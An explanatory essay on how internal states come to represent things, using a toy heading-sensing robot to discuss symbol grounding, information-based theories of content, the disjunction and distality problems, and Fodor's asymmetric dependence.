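# How internal states come to represent things in the world: sensory connection and structural correspondence

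## What has to be explained when a state is said to represent something

A mental representation is a state inside a person, an animal or a machine that stands for something else, usually something outside. Cognitive scientists use such states in many of their explanations. For example, a rat finds its way back to food because activity in its brain represents where it is, and a pedestrian steps back from the kerb because she represents the approaching cab. These explanations leave open the older philosophical question of how a physical event in one place can be about a thing in another, which arises even for very simple machines.

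Imagine a robot on an open floor that turns on the spot in steps of 45 degrees, so it can face eight directions. A lamp stands to the north, far enough away that its direction doesn't noticeably change as the robot moves around the floor. Eight light sensors are spaced 45 degrees apart around the robot's rim. Sensor 1 points straight ahead and the numbers run anticlockwise, so sensor 3 points to the robot's left. Inside the robot is a ring of eight units, each of which can have a low or a high voltage. Each sensor is wired to the unit with the same number, and the circuit allows only one unit to go high at a time, the one whose sensor receives the most light. When the robot faces north, the lamp shines on sensor 1 and unit 1 is high. When the robot turns one step clockwise to face north-east, the light falls on sensor 2 and unit 2 goes high instead. When it faces east, the lamp is directly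 to its left and unit 3 is high. The ring feeds a steering circuit, which keeps the robot turning until the unit selected on a dial goes high.

The designer intends the active unit to stand for the robot's heading, and takes activity in unit 3 to mean that the robot faces east. But a physicist would find only a voltage in unit 3, say five volts. Five volts in a doorbell are not about anything, so we have to explain what makes the five volts in unit 3 about a heading.

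Philosophers distinguish a representation's *vehicle* from its *content*, and Frances Egan gives the usual definitions in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, here the high voltage in unit 3. The content is what the vehicle represents, here that the robot faces east, and it determines the condition under which the representation is accurate. A representation has all its effects through its vehicle, so the steering circuit responds to the voltage and would respond in the same way if the voltage represented something else. Candidates for content are *proximal* if they lie at the sense organ, like the light on sensor 3, and *distal* if they lie out in the world, like the lamp and the robot's heading relative to it.

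Egan illustrates the distinction with an adding machine and two mappings. A realization function, *f*<sub>R</sub>, connects the machine's physical states with the states that matter to its working, for instance numerals. An interpretation function, *f*<sub>I</sub>, takes the numerals to numbers. The machine adds if, whenever it is in states that stand for *n* and *m* under the two mappings, its mechanism brings about a state that stands for *n* + *m*. In the robot, *f*<sub>R</sub> sorts the voltages into eight states, "unit *k* is active" for *k* from 1 to 8, and *f*<sub>I</sub> takes each of these to a heading:

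*f*<sub>I</sub>(*k*) = 45(*k* − 1) degrees clockwise from north.

*f*<sub>I</sub> assigns unit 3 a heading of 90 degrees, which is east. An electrician can justify *f*<sub>R</sub> with a voltmeter, but no instrument of that sort can justify *f*<sub>I</sub>. A rival function on which unit *k* stands for the *k*th note of a major scale fits a diagram of the ring just as well. If the musical reading is wrong, it is because of facts other than the voltages.

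### Status, content and format

Saying that a state represents something raises three questions, and an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to another. The status question is what makes the state a representation at all. The content question is which item it represents, if it is a representation. The format question is what form the representation takes.

A causal connection does not settle whether a state is a representation. *What does it mean to represent?* (Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, 2022) points out that fire causes smoke and smoke is good evidence of fire, but nobody would call the smoke a representation of the fire. The entry on mental representation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes a similar point with tree rings. A forester can count the rings in a stump to find the tree's age, but nothing in the tree uses them. Many theorists conclude that a representation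 needs a consumer, which is a mechanism that uses it, as well as a producer that creates it. In the robot, the sensors are the producer and the steering circuit is the consumer.

However, use alone seems too weak a requirement. In a row of falling dominoes, the second tile's fall is a sign that the first fell, and it knocks down the third. Yet Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya see nothing to gain from saying that the second tile represents the first to the third, because the second tile's fall already includes whatever the first contributed. They conclude that a state can represent something only if it can occur when that thing is absent. The robot is a borderline case by that standard, because its sensors push its units much as one tile pushes the next. Theorists agree that river pebbles are not representations and that some activity in the visual brain probably is, but they disagree about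 other borderline cases, such as the alarm calls of vervet monkeys and the chemical signalling of bacteria.

Once a state counts as a representation, the content question is why it represents one thing and not another. Certain cells in the rat's hippocampus fire when the animal is in a particular spot, and most researchers take the firing to represent places and not, as the encyclopedia's entry puts it, days of the week. A theory of content has to explain why. For unit 3, ruling out the musical scale is easier than deciding whether the unit represents the heading, the position of the lamp, or only the light on sensor 3, because in ordinary conditions these three vary together.

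The robot could represent the same eight headings in a different format. Suppose the designer replaces the ring with three switches that record the heading as a binary number, with 000 for north, 001 for north-east, 010 for east and so on. A single step from south-east to south then changes 011 to 100 and flips every switch, whereas in the ring it moves the activity from one unit to its neighbour. Such differences affect what a system can easily compute. They were central to a long dispute in psychology over mental imagery, in which Stephen Kosslyn held that the underlying representations are like pictures and Zenon Pylyshyn that they are like sentences.

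Ramsey (2016), in *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, argues that philosophers have often treated theories as rivals when one was about content and the other about the functional role that makes a state a representation. Such theories may be complementary. Separating the two questions is good advice, but it has limits. On some accounts, the arrangement of the vehicles fixes their content, so the question of format cannot be separated from the question of content.

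### Why content is hard to fit into nature

Most relations that the sciences study hold between things that exist. One thing can collide with another, weigh more than it or lie north of it only if both exist. Representation does not seem to require this. A traveller can think about a train that has not arrived, and a villager can fear tree spirits even though no spirit has ever had any physical relation to the villager. The Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano made "direction toward an object" the mark of the mental in 1874, and these cases show that the object need not exist.

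Representations can also be wrong. In an example from Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, someone sees a piece of rope on a path and takes it for a snake. The rope reflected light and the light activated the cells it was bound to activate, so the mistake appears only when the resulting state is compared with its content. The robot can make the same kind of mistake. If it faces south, with the lamp behind it, and a visitor holds a strong torch to its left, unit 3 goes high. The robot then misrepresents its heading if the content of unit 3 is that the robot faces east, but the same voltage is accurate if the content is that sensor 3 has the most light.

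The example supports Egan's claim that determinate content and the possibility of error require each other. A theory that does not specify a state's accuracy condition cannot identify the cases in which that condition fails. The example also explains why a bare causal account runs into difficulty so early. If a state represented whatever caused it, it could never be wrong. This difficulty is known as the disjunction problem and has a large literature.

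Representation also has a direction. Unit 3 may represent the heading, but the heading does not represent unit 3. Any theory based on likeness has to explain this, because if unit 3 is like the heading, then the heading is also like unit 3.

Most philosophers in this field do not accept aboutness as a basic feature of the world, alongside mass and charge. Jerry Fodor, in a remark that Egan quotes, wrote: "If aboutness is real, it must be something else." He meant that a state must have its content because of facts that are not themselves about anything. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, gives the example of John, who judges that the sun is bright, and asks which natural facts, open to scientific study, give his judgement that content. An answer that mentioned what John understands, or what someone else takes him to mean, would assume what it was supposed to explain. The facts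 that give a state its content are said to *ground* that content.

### Lent meaning and the dictionary

Many physical objects have content without raising these difficulties. The word "lamp" in a book is a patch of ink, and it is about lamps because readers and writers of English use it that way. Philosophers call such content *derived*. Content that a state has without an outside interpreter is *original*, or intrinsic. If all content were derived, the interpreters' own thoughts would also need interpreters, and the explanation could never begin.

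The robot's designer can give unit 3 a derived content with her table of units and headings, and she could give it a different one by writing a new table. This does not yet show that unit 3 has a content independent of the table, which the table could describe correctly or incorrectly. The same doubt applies to neuroscience. Suppose scientists say that activity in a visual area represents colour, but they choose for themselves which conditions matter. According to the encyclopedia's entry, they then have a theory of what the activity represents for scientists, but they wanted a theory of what it represents for the brain that contains it.

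Egan thinks this is less of a problem than it sounds. In her view, a computational theory can fully explain how an organism succeeds at a task by citing the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the steps by which it does so, and the regular connections between its states and the surroundings. Talk of content is a gloss on that theory. It helps people see how the theory answers their original question, and their interests decide between candidate contents when the natural facts do not. A biologist interested in how a frog lives in its pond will say that a certain cell represents flies, while one who studies the frog's visual mechanisms may prefer "small dark moving thing". Much of Egan's case rests on the failure of naturalistic theories, so far, to deliver determinate contents, so it is only as strong as the case against those theories. She does accept that the connections between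 a state and its surroundings limit which glosses anyone may put on it.

*The Symbol Grounding Problem*, by the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), contains the best-known statement of the demand for original content. Harnad was criticizing the theory that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes, as in a conventional computer program. He asks readers to imagine having to learn Chinese from a dictionary written wholly in Chinese, where each string of characters they look up leads only to more characters. His sample entry defines the character for "zebra" by those for "horse" and "stripes". A reader who knows no Chinese learns from it only that one shape goes with two others. Since the dictionary is finite and defines its words only by one another, anyone who keeps looking up words must eventually come back to ones already looked up.

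Harnad considers it difficult for an adult who already speaks one language to learn another from a dictionary alone. Cryptologists have done something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on word frequencies, a first language and their knowledge of what people tend to write about. Harnad thinks a learner with only a dictionary could not learn a *first* language, and that a purely symbolic mind would be in exactly this learner's position.

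A bigger dictionary does not help. Harnad allows the learner all of Chinese literature and every Chinese computer program, and says that the task remains just as hopeless. The learner lacks a connection between symbols and something that is not a symbol. Each new sentence only connects symbols with one another, and no number of those connections can supply the missing one. The cryptologists' success does show that patterns among symbols contain a good deal of information for readers who already know a world to match them against. Harnad judges that a reader without such knowledge would get nowhere, but he does not prove it, and anyone who expects structure to fix content has to dispute that judgement.

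Harnad is also unconvinced that one need only connect the symbols to the world "in the right way", through cameras and other attachments. He replies that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem. His own solution begins from the senses. If the eight wires from the robot's sensors were cut and the units passed their activity around the ring among themselves, unit 3 would still come after unit 2 and before unit 4, as a word has its place among other words, but it would no longer be obvious that unit 3 has anything to do with east.

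### Which kind of grounding

Since 1990 "grounding" has become a popular word, and researchers who use it are often discussing different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which takes Harnad's question to language models trained on text, distinguish five senses:

- Referential grounding connects a representation with what it stands for in the world, as the name "Paris" with the city.
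- Sensorimotor grounding ties a word or concept to perceptual and motor representations in the same system, as "football" to the look of a pitch and the feel of a kick.
- Relational grounding links a word with other words, as "bachelor" with "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to make sure that they have understood one another.
- Epistemic grounding ties expressions to a store of information, such as the medical database that a diagnostic program consults.

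The question about unit 3 is one of referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as the most fundamental of the five kinds of grounding, and they are right where Harnad's problem is concerned. Linking the word "football" with an image of a kick links one representation with another, but doesn't explain what makes the image an image of kicking. They also insist that a system can have states with content without having a mind, understanding a language or being conscious. An account of unit 3 need not credit the robot with any of these.

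Aristotle compared perception to wax, which takes the imprint of a signet ring without the iron or the gold. The comparison contains two ideas about how a state comes to be about something. The ring causes the mark, and the mark has the ring's shape. Philosophers have tended to build on one or the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the history of the subject broadly into causal theories and "formal" ones, which appeal to features of the mental state itself. On the causal view, a state is about something because of a mechanical connection that runs through the senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal theories of mental content* (2010) starts from the idea that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. Unit 3 would then be about facing east because, when the robot faces east, light from the lamp strikes sensor 3 and drives the unit. The structural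 view starts from the whole set of states. The eight units form a ring, as the eight headings do, and a 45-degree turn moves the activity along by one unit. On this view, unit 3 is about facing east because of its place in an arrangement that matches that of the headings and changes in step with them.

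## How a sensory connection gives an internal state its object

Harnad's answer to the dictionary problem relies on physical connections, like the wires from the robot's sensors to its units, which work whether or not anybody consults the designer's table. Such connections begin with *transduction*, the conversion of one kind of energy into another at a sense organ, such as light into an electric current. He held that no program can perform transduction by itself, because a simulated light sensor detects no light.

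### From the sense organ to a category

A sense organ receives only an object's *projection*, the pattern the object casts on it. A horse casts one shape on the retina from the side and another from the front. Harnad distinguishes between discriminating such inputs and identifying them. Discriminating means judging whether two inputs are the same and, if not, how much they differ. Identifying means giving an input the same response, usually an arbitrary name, as every other member of its category. A child on a beach can see that two shells differ without being able to name either.

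Harnad thinks discrimination depends on *iconic representations*, internal copies of the sensory projection that keep its shape. To compare two horses, the visual system lays one icon over the other and registers how badly they match, so no inner spectator has to look at them. In a reply on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, Harnad (1987) offered some evidence for icons. People can match a shape against one that has just disappeared, and they can rotate a shape in imagination. He thought a lingering copy explained these abilities more simply than a stored description would.

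Icons are no use for identification because there are too many of them, and the icons of horses blend into those of mules and donkeys without a gap. Harnad therefore adds *categorical representations*, which come from a filter that discards most of the icon and keeps only the features that reliably separate members of a category from whatever the creature might confuse with them. In Harnad's view, identification is always relative to the alternatives. On a farm with only horses and hens, counting legs would be enough to pick out the horses, but if a cow arrived, the filter would have to change.

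One can recover the projection from an icon but not from a category, and the robot makes it easy to see why. Suppose its eight sensors read (0, 30, 90, 30, 0, 0, 0, 0) when it faces east. A circuit that doubled every reading and stored the results would hold an icon, because halving the stored numbers gives back the readings. The ring holds much less. If *p* is the list of readings and *p*<sub>k</sub> is the reading at sensor *k*, the ring computes

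*c*(*p*) = the *k* for which *p*<sub>k</sub> is largest,

which in this case is 3. With the lamp turned down, the readings might be (0, 10, 40, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0), and *c*(*p*) would again be 3. Since two different projections give the same result, no procedure can work back from "unit 3 is active" to the right one. By this test the ring is a categorical representation with eight categories. The loss of information is useful, because a steering circuit that had to allow for the brightness of the lamp would have a harder job.

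Harnad's sensory connection depends on a likeness, so his account combines two routes that philosophers tend to keep apart. In another Usenet exchange, Harnad (1987) made "structural correspondence" with the projection the criterion for being an icon. He called categories "micro-iconic", because they correspond in the same way to the few features they keep, and he held that only symbols lack any such correspondence. But he also took structural correspondence to mean that the physical process from projection to icon is invertible, and invertibility alone is a weaker condition than likeness. If someone shuffled the eight wires leading to the icon, a person with a list of the wires could still recover every reading. But when the robot turned and the light moved to the next sensor, the pattern in the icon would no longer move to the next place. Invertibility therefore preserves the information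 without guaranteeing that neighbouring things have neighbouring representations, which rotating a shape in imagination also seems to require.

Harnad proposed that a neural network could learn the filter from corrections. Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad (2002), in *Symbol Grounding and the Symbolic Theft Hypothesis*, describe an early test by Harnad, Hanson and Lubin. Their network had eight input units and received lines of different lengths as strings of digits. In an "iconic" code a line of length 4 was 11110000, and in a "positional" code, which resembles the robot's ring, it was 00010000. The network first learned to reproduce each input at its output, and the experimenters measured the distances between its internal patterns for the different lines. It then learned to sort the lines into short, middle and long. After this training, the patterns for lines in the same category were closer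 together, and those for lines in different categories were further apart. People show the same effect, known as categorical perception, with colours and speech sounds.

The experiment supports the claim that a network can learn the right kind of filter. It does not test grounding, because the experimenters typed in the digits and no light from any line reached the network. Harnad accepted this limit in a later paper, where he distinguished such "toy nets" from the system he had in mind, whose input would be the sensory projection itself.

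Some philosophers doubt that there is a common feature for the filter to detect. Wittgenstein argued that no feature is common to all games, and a critic may say the same of all the views of all horses. Harnad replies that people reliably sort horses by looking at them, so something in the projections must make this possible, and that introspection is a poor way to search for it. The reply is good if the "feature" may be a complicated combination of simpler ones, as he allows. It is also supported by image-recognition networks, which have since learned to tell photographs of horses from photographs of cows without a list of features from their designers. The reply is weaker for games, and Harnad would treat such categories as partly built from descriptions.

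### From a few names to many

Once a filter picks out horses, the creature can attach a name to its output. Harnad doesn't yet count the name as meaningful. A creature that produces "horse" whenever it meets one has a label for horses, but the label is not short for "this is a horse", because the creature has no "this" or "is" to combine it with. Meaning requires names that combine into descriptions. His example is the same dictionary entry that was no help to the reader without Chinese:

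"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes".

Someone who can already identify horses and stripes by sight could use this entry to pick out a zebra the first time they see one. The new symbol is connected to the world through the symbols for horses and stripes, with the help of a few logical words such as "not" and "all".

Inheritance also lets Harnad explain how words for things that do not exist can be grounded. *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem* (Harnad, 1993) introduces the "peekaboo unicorn", a horse with a horn that vanishes without trace whenever anyone turns their senses or an instrument on it. Nobody could observe such an animal, but Harnad considers its name as well grounded as "zebra", as long as "horse", "horn", "vanish" and the other words in its description are grounded. The same explanation could cover the villager's tree spirits. This is a clear advantage over any view that requires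 each thought to have its own causal link to its object, since nothing can have a causal link to a spirit that doesn't exist.

Harnad holds that some set of words must have a direct link to the senses, but he does not insist that "horse" is one of them. Cangelosi and colleagues supposed that a fairly small vocabulary, together with an English dictionary, would let a person understand any English sentence. Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and others (2016), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, measured how small that vocabulary could be. They treated a dictionary as a network with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps to define. They repeatedly removed the words that define no others until no such words remained, which left about 10 per cent of the dictionary. Among the remaining words, definitions run in circles, as they would if "big" were defined as "large" and "large"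 as "big". A person must learn at least one word in every circle by some means other than a definition. The smallest set of words that breaks all the circles, which graph theorists call a minimum feedback vertex set, came to about 1 per cent of the dictionary, or about 500 words in a dictionary of 50,000.

This makes the demand for sensory connections look modest, but the figure is based on definitions and rests on the assumption that anyone who understands a definition understands the word defined. That assumption is generous, since a definition of "zebra" made from "horse" and "stripes" would also fit a horse with painted stripes. Every dictionary also has a huge number of these smallest sets, so the analysis does not identify which words people actually learn through their senses. Each set draws partly on a central group of words that people learn early and use often. These words are less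 concrete than the words immediately around them, and a child could not learn all of them just by having someone point.

### Which thing the connection reaches

Harnad's scheme connects a name such as "horse" with a pattern at the sense organ, which leaves open whether it also connects the name with horses. John Cugini pressed him on this in the AIList Digest (1987), a mailing list for artificial intelligence researchers. He asked why grounding should depend on invertibility, the ability to work back from a sensation to what produced it, and not on causation or resemblance. A mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light, so no one can tell from the sensation which light produced it, yet young children know what "yellow" means.

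Harnad (1987) replied on Usenet three days later that he had never claimed one could work back to the distal object. He held that one can recover only the sensory projection from an icon. "I don't believe in distal magic," he wrote, and he described his proposal as beginning at the skin and going inward. If a creature cannot tell two lights apart, they are the same to it. Similarly, an X is whatever the creature's current filter picks out from the things it has met so far, and that filter may change later. Harnad accepted that there is a historical fact about which objects cast the projections, but he left that fact to an outside observer.

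The answer deals with the yellow lights, provided that "projection" means the receptors' response and not the light that falls on them, because the eye's colour receptors respond alike to both lights. But it also gives up an explanation of reference, which many readers expected from a theory of grounding. Harnad does not entirely reject reference, and in his 1990 paper he writes of the object categories "to which the elementary symbols refer". But nothing in his scheme explains why "horse" refers to horses and not to horse-shaped patterns on the retina.

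By 1993 Harnad was explicit that grounding was never meant to rule out other interpretations of a system's symbols. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater had taken the grounding problem to be that one can always reinterpret those symbols. Harnad replied that symbols could be ungrounded even if they had only one possible interpretation, because that interpretation might still come from someone outside the system. He wanted a robot that would go on picking out cats when it produced "cat", whether or not anyone took the word to mean cats. He added that grounding is not the same as meaning, and that he was only betting that a robot with all of a person's abilities would have meanings too. Someone who wants to know what unit 3 is about therefore needs a theory of the whole path from the lamp to the unit, including the part outside the system.

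### Information about a distant fact

Fred Dretske (1981) supplied the best-known theory of this kind in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. He started from the everyday sense in which smoke carries the information that there is a fire, whether or not anyone sees it. His condition is strict. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1,

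where *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The signal has to make the fact certain, and the fact must not have been certain beforehand.

Dretske also made a distinction similar to Harnad's between icon and category. A signal carries a fact in "analog" form if it also carries more specific information about the same thing, and in "digital" form if it doesn't. A photograph showing that a cup has coffee in it also shows how full and how dark the cup is, whereas the sentence "the cup has coffee in it" leaves out those details.

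Suppose the robot's eight headings are equally likely. Each has a probability of 1/8, and to learn which one is actual is to receive log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits of information, the equivalent of three yes-or-no answers. If the right unit always goes high, the ring carries all 3 bits and meets Dretske's condition. Real circuits are noisy. Suppose that the right unit goes high with probability 0.9 and each of its neighbours with probability 0.05. Shannon's mutual information measures how much, on average, the active unit *U* reduces uncertainty about the heading *H*:

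I(*H*; *U*) = (uncertainty about *U*) − (uncertainty about *U* once *H* is known).

All the units are active equally often, so the first term is 3 bits. The second is −0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 − 2 × 0.05 log<sub>2</sub> 0.05, or about 0.57 bits. The mutual information is therefore about 2.43 bits.

Most of the information has survived, but unit 3 no longer carries the information that the robot faces east. Dretske requires the probability of east to be 1 when the unit is high, and it is now 0.9. A high value guarantees only that the robot faces north-east, east or south-east. Yet it seems perverse to say that a unit that is right nine times in ten is about a range of three headings.

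Dretske required certainty because he wanted information to pass along a chain. If *A* carries the information that *B*, and *B* carries the information that *C*, then *A* should carry the information that *C*, much as a photocopy of a photocopy still carries the original text. Any threshold below certainty breaks this principle. In a chain of five links that each work nine times in ten, all five work only about 59 per cent of the time. Dretske tried to make certainty attainable by treating the channel's normal conditions as fixed, which let him ignore the chance of a broken wire or a visitor with a torch. This helps with rare breakdowns, but not with a ring that is noisy even when it works normally. It also raises the question of who decides which conditions are normal. If the theorist decides, what the state represents again depends on an outside interpreter.

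Marius Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) does not require certainty and instead compares the candidates. It holds that a state stands for the item with which it has the strongest statistical association, provided that the item is also more strongly associated with this state than with any other. Usher measures the association by how much a single pairing contributes to the mutual information, log<sub>2</sub> [P(state | item) / P(state)]. For unit 3 and east it is log<sub>2</sub> (0.9 / 0.125), or about 2.85. For unit 3 and north-east it is log<sub>2</sub> (0.05 / 0.125), or about −1.32. The association with east is much stronger, so unit 3 can be about east even when it goes high at north-east.

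Usher's measure is based on how likely the state is given the item, rather than how likely the item is given the state. If the robot spends 93 per cent of its time facing north-east and 1 per cent facing each of the other directions, then when unit 3 goes high, the robot is facing north-east about 83 per cent of the time and east only about 16 per cent. If a state stood for its most probable cause, unit 3 would stand for north-east. On Usher's theory it still stands for east, because unit 3 is far more likely to go high when the robot faces east than when it faces north-east. This seems the better result. A smoke alarm in a small kitchen may go off for burnt toast much more often than for fires, but few people would say that the alarm stands for burnt toast.

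In *How Neurons Mean* (2000), Chris Eliasmith developed a similar theory for neurons. He looked for the set of events on which a neuron's response has the highest statistical dependence "under all stimulus conditions". This qualification prevents a short or unusual run of experience from fixing the content. It also fits how neuroscientists present many different stimuli and record which ones a cell responds to. But Eliasmith then has to specify which conditions "all" includes, and a visitor's torch is presumably one of them.

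### Whether the designers supply the meaning

Causal relations can distinguish between interpretations that a program's internal workings leave open. In an example from Georges Rey, which a correspondent of Harnad's brought up in the AIList Digest, a chess program might be identical, once compiled, to a program for plotting strategy in the Six Day War. If one copy is connected to a chessboard and the other to reports from the front, they no longer seem to be about the same thing. Harnad agreed but pointed out that in such a small system the engineers wire in the interpretation they already have in mind. He thought nobody would suppose such a system was thinking.

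Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi (2005) turned this kind of worry into a test in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*. Under their "zero semantical commitment condition", a system may begin with abilities such as perception and computation, but it may not begin with meanings or receive them from someone who already has them. They reviewed fifteen years of proposals and concluded that none passed. Harnad's proposal fails, in their view, because his network learns from corrections. If a trainer tells the network which images show horses, the network relies on the trainer's understanding of "horse".

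Harnad had already described a case without a trainer, in which an edible kind of mushroom looks very like a mildly poisonous one. Someone who eats the poisonous kind gets sick, and someone who refuses the edible kind goes hungry. These consequences correct the network, and the body can react to a poisonous mushroom without having a concept of one. The example meets the objection as Taddeo and Floridi state it, but it does so by making mistakes harmful to the eater. It therefore relies on the filter's function as well as on what the filter responds to.

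A theory breaks Taddeo and Floridi's condition only if it has to mention the designer's intentions to explain the unit's content. She had headings in mind when she ran a wire from sensor 3 to unit 3, but that alone does not break the condition, because the wire is not a meaning and an identical wire could have got there by accident. In 2007, Taddeo and Floridi proposed a solution in which an agent's first meanings come from its own actions. It did not end the dispute, and Krystyna Bielecka replied in 2015 with *Why Taddeo and Floridi did not solve the symbol grounding problem*.

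Luc Steels declared the matter closed in the title of his 2008 paper, *The Symbol Grounding Problem Has Been Solved. So What's Next?* His evidence came from robots that play language games. In a typical game, two robots look at the same group of coloured objects. One robot, the speaker, chooses an object and finds a colour category that separates it from the others, or makes a new one. It then produces a word for that category, inventing one if necessary. The hearer uses its own categories to guess which object the speaker chose, and points to it. If the guess is wrong, the speaker points to the right object, and both robots adjust their words and categories. Over many games, a population of robots settles on a shared vocabulary and similar categories without a human supplying either.

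A critic can reply that the programmers wrote the game's rules for taking turns, decided what counts as success and made the robots treat pointing as indicating an object. If the gesture is already *about* the object, some meaning was there at the start. Steels's supporters can answer that pointing is just a movement that causes the other robot's camera to turn, which seems fair. By Harnad's standard the robots would still be toys, because they do a tiny part of what people do. He did not count even a device that names real objects from their projections as having a semantics.

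Steels's robots have one advantage over a single robot with a single camera. The speaker and the hearer stand in different places and receive different images, so the object is what they have in common when a game succeeds. That is some reason to take their words to be about objects rather than images. This result is much more limited than the one Steels claims in his title, but it goes further than Harnad's scheme, which starts at the sensory surface.

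### What covariation is good for

A system can use a sensory connection to guide its behaviour. Suppose the dial on the noisy robot selects unit 3 and the robot starts facing north. It turns clockwise one step at a time, takes a new reading after each step and stops when unit 3 goes high. It will end up facing east about 94 per cent of the time. If the units went high at random, it would do so about 17 per cent of the time. The association between unit 3 and east explains the difference, and it would exist even if the designer had never written the table.

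The sensory connection links each unit to its heading separately. If someone crossed the wires so that the unit for east sat between those for north and south-west, the ring would still carry 2.43 bits and each unit would still have its own heading. The total of 2.43 bits therefore doesn't determine which unit goes with which heading, and the connection doesn't explain why the units should form a ring.

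The sensory connection also does not settle which point along the path is the content. Since the heading and the lamp's direction vary together, unit 3 carries equal information about both. The heading affects the unit only through the light on the sensors, so by a theorem of information theory, the unit carries at least as much information about the light as about the heading. If content depended only on the strength of the association, the heading would never be a better candidate than the lamp's direction or the light. Eliasmith added a further condition to keep the content from being assigned to the sense organ instead. The connection alone also gives no reason to count unit 3's response to the visitor's torch as a mistake.

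## How a state can be wrong, and which link in the causal chain it is about

Suppose someone switches off the lamp to the north and shines a torch at the robot from the east. When the robot faces east, the torch is straight ahead, so its light falls on sensor 1 and unit 1 goes high. The designer's table pairs unit 1 with north, so according to the table the robot is mistaken. But as long as only one light is on at a time, unit 1 goes high when, and only when, the robot faces the lamp in the north or a torch. If a state represents whatever it correlates with best, unit 1 represents "facing north or facing a torch", so it is correct in both cases.

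This is again what Fodor called the *disjunction problem*. A disjunction is a list of alternatives joined by "or", and one can always add another alternative to cover another apparent mistake.

The *distality problem* is to say which link in the causal chain from the lamp to unit 1 the unit represents, since it correlates at least as well with the light on sensor 1 as with the robot's heading. Perception seems to represent things beyond the sense organ. Someone who sees a chair across the room tries to walk over and sit on it, which would make no sense if she saw only a pattern on her retina. Solving the disjunction problem would not be enough to explain this, because even in a building without torches, light would fall on sensor 1 every time the robot faced north.

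### Toads and cardboard bars

Philosophers often test theories of content on frogs and toads, which seem to make simple mistakes. From the late 1960s, the German zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert studied how common toads recognize prey. He put a hungry toad in a glass cylinder and moved a small piece of black cardboard around it at a constant speed against a white background. A toad turns towards its prey before it strikes, so an interested toad kept turning to follow the cardboard. Ewert counted the turns in a fixed time and compared the counts for different shapes.

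Ewert showed toads a cardboard bar moving in the direction of its long side, as a worm crawls. The longer the bar, the more often the toads turned towards it, up to a limit. When he stood the same bar on end and moved it at right angles to its long side, they turned less often as it got longer, and soon ignored it. They turned towards small squares but ducked or turned away from large ones. Since the bar was the same piece of cardboard in both positions, the toads must have been responding to shape in relation to movement.

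Ewert also recorded from cells in the optic tectum, a visual area of the toad's brain. One class, the T5(2) cells, fired most for the worm-like bar, less for a square and least for the bar stood on end, much as the toad itself responded. Damage to a neighbouring region removed this selectivity, and toads then snapped at almost anything that moved.

The firing of the T5(2) cells is a plausible vehicle, but its content could be food, a worm, a small thing moving lengthwise, or just a pattern on the retina. If the content is food or a worm, the toad was wrong about the cardboard bar, but if it is a small thing moving lengthwise, the toad was right, even though the bar was cardboard.

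### Answers from learning and from laws

Dretske's 1981 answer relied on a learning period. Suppose the wires between the robot's sensors and its ring were connected wrongly at first, and the designer spent a week correcting them with the lamp on and no torches in the building. By the end of the week, unit 1 went high only when the robot faced north. On Dretske's view, this training fixes what the unit represents, and the unit is wrong if anything else later sets it off. Similarly, we think a child who learned "dog" from clear examples in good light is mistaken when she later uses the word for a fox at dusk.

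Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of learning. Children go on misusing and correcting a word for a long time. Even if learning had a clear end, a torch on the last afternoon of the training week would have set off unit 1 just as a torch does now. The training therefore fits "north or torch" as well as it fits "north". If the designer replies that she was teaching the robot about north, the content depends on her intentions, which the theory was supposed to do without. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, adds that learners rarely meet a perfect correlation even during training, and that studies of expertise show people improving for decades.

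Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. This allows for error, because a thing can fail to perform its function, but Dretske saw that it does not settle what the state is about. Some marine bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen contain tiny magnets, which guide them down along the earth's magnetic field to sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim up to their deaths. The magnets seem to have misrepresented where the safe sediment was, but perhaps their function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. The magnets' evolutionary history fits both descriptions, because they helped the bacteria find the sediment by responding to the field.

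Dretske responded by requiring that the animal be able to keep learning new signs of the same distant thing. No fixed list of signs at its sense organs then matches its state, so the distant thing is a better candidate for what the state represents. Philosophers still disagree about whether this works, since at any given moment the animal has learned only a limited number of signs, which could be listed. The requirement would also leave the T5(2) cells in the toad without determinate content, because the toad's response to worm-like shapes is largely inborn. The same would be true of any perception that people are born with.

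Fodor's own proposal, *asymmetric dependence*, compares laws instead of periods of time. Suppose that dogs cause a brain state D, and that foxes sometimes cause it too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory, D means *dog* if:

1. It is a law that dogs cause D.
2. Anything else that causes D does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at the time in question, and is not just a matter of which law came first.

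Foxes cause D because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs stopped causing D, foxes would stop too, but if people became better at telling foxes from dogs, dogs would still cause D. The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a bell only because food had made them salivate first, though nobody thinks that salivation means food. The theory needs no teacher or learning period, and it covers thoughts as well as perceptions. For example, the question "What kind of animal is Fido?" can also cause D, presumably only because dogs do.

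The robot does not fit this pattern. If someone moved the lamp away from the north, facing north would stop activating unit 1, but facing a torch would still activate it. The effect of the torch therefore doesn't depend on the effect of facing north. Both depend on the light on sensor 1, so Fodor's conditions pick out the light as the content. A similar argument applies to the toad. If worms came to look different, cardboard bars would still activate the T5(2) cells, because bars and worms both activate them by producing a pattern on the retina.

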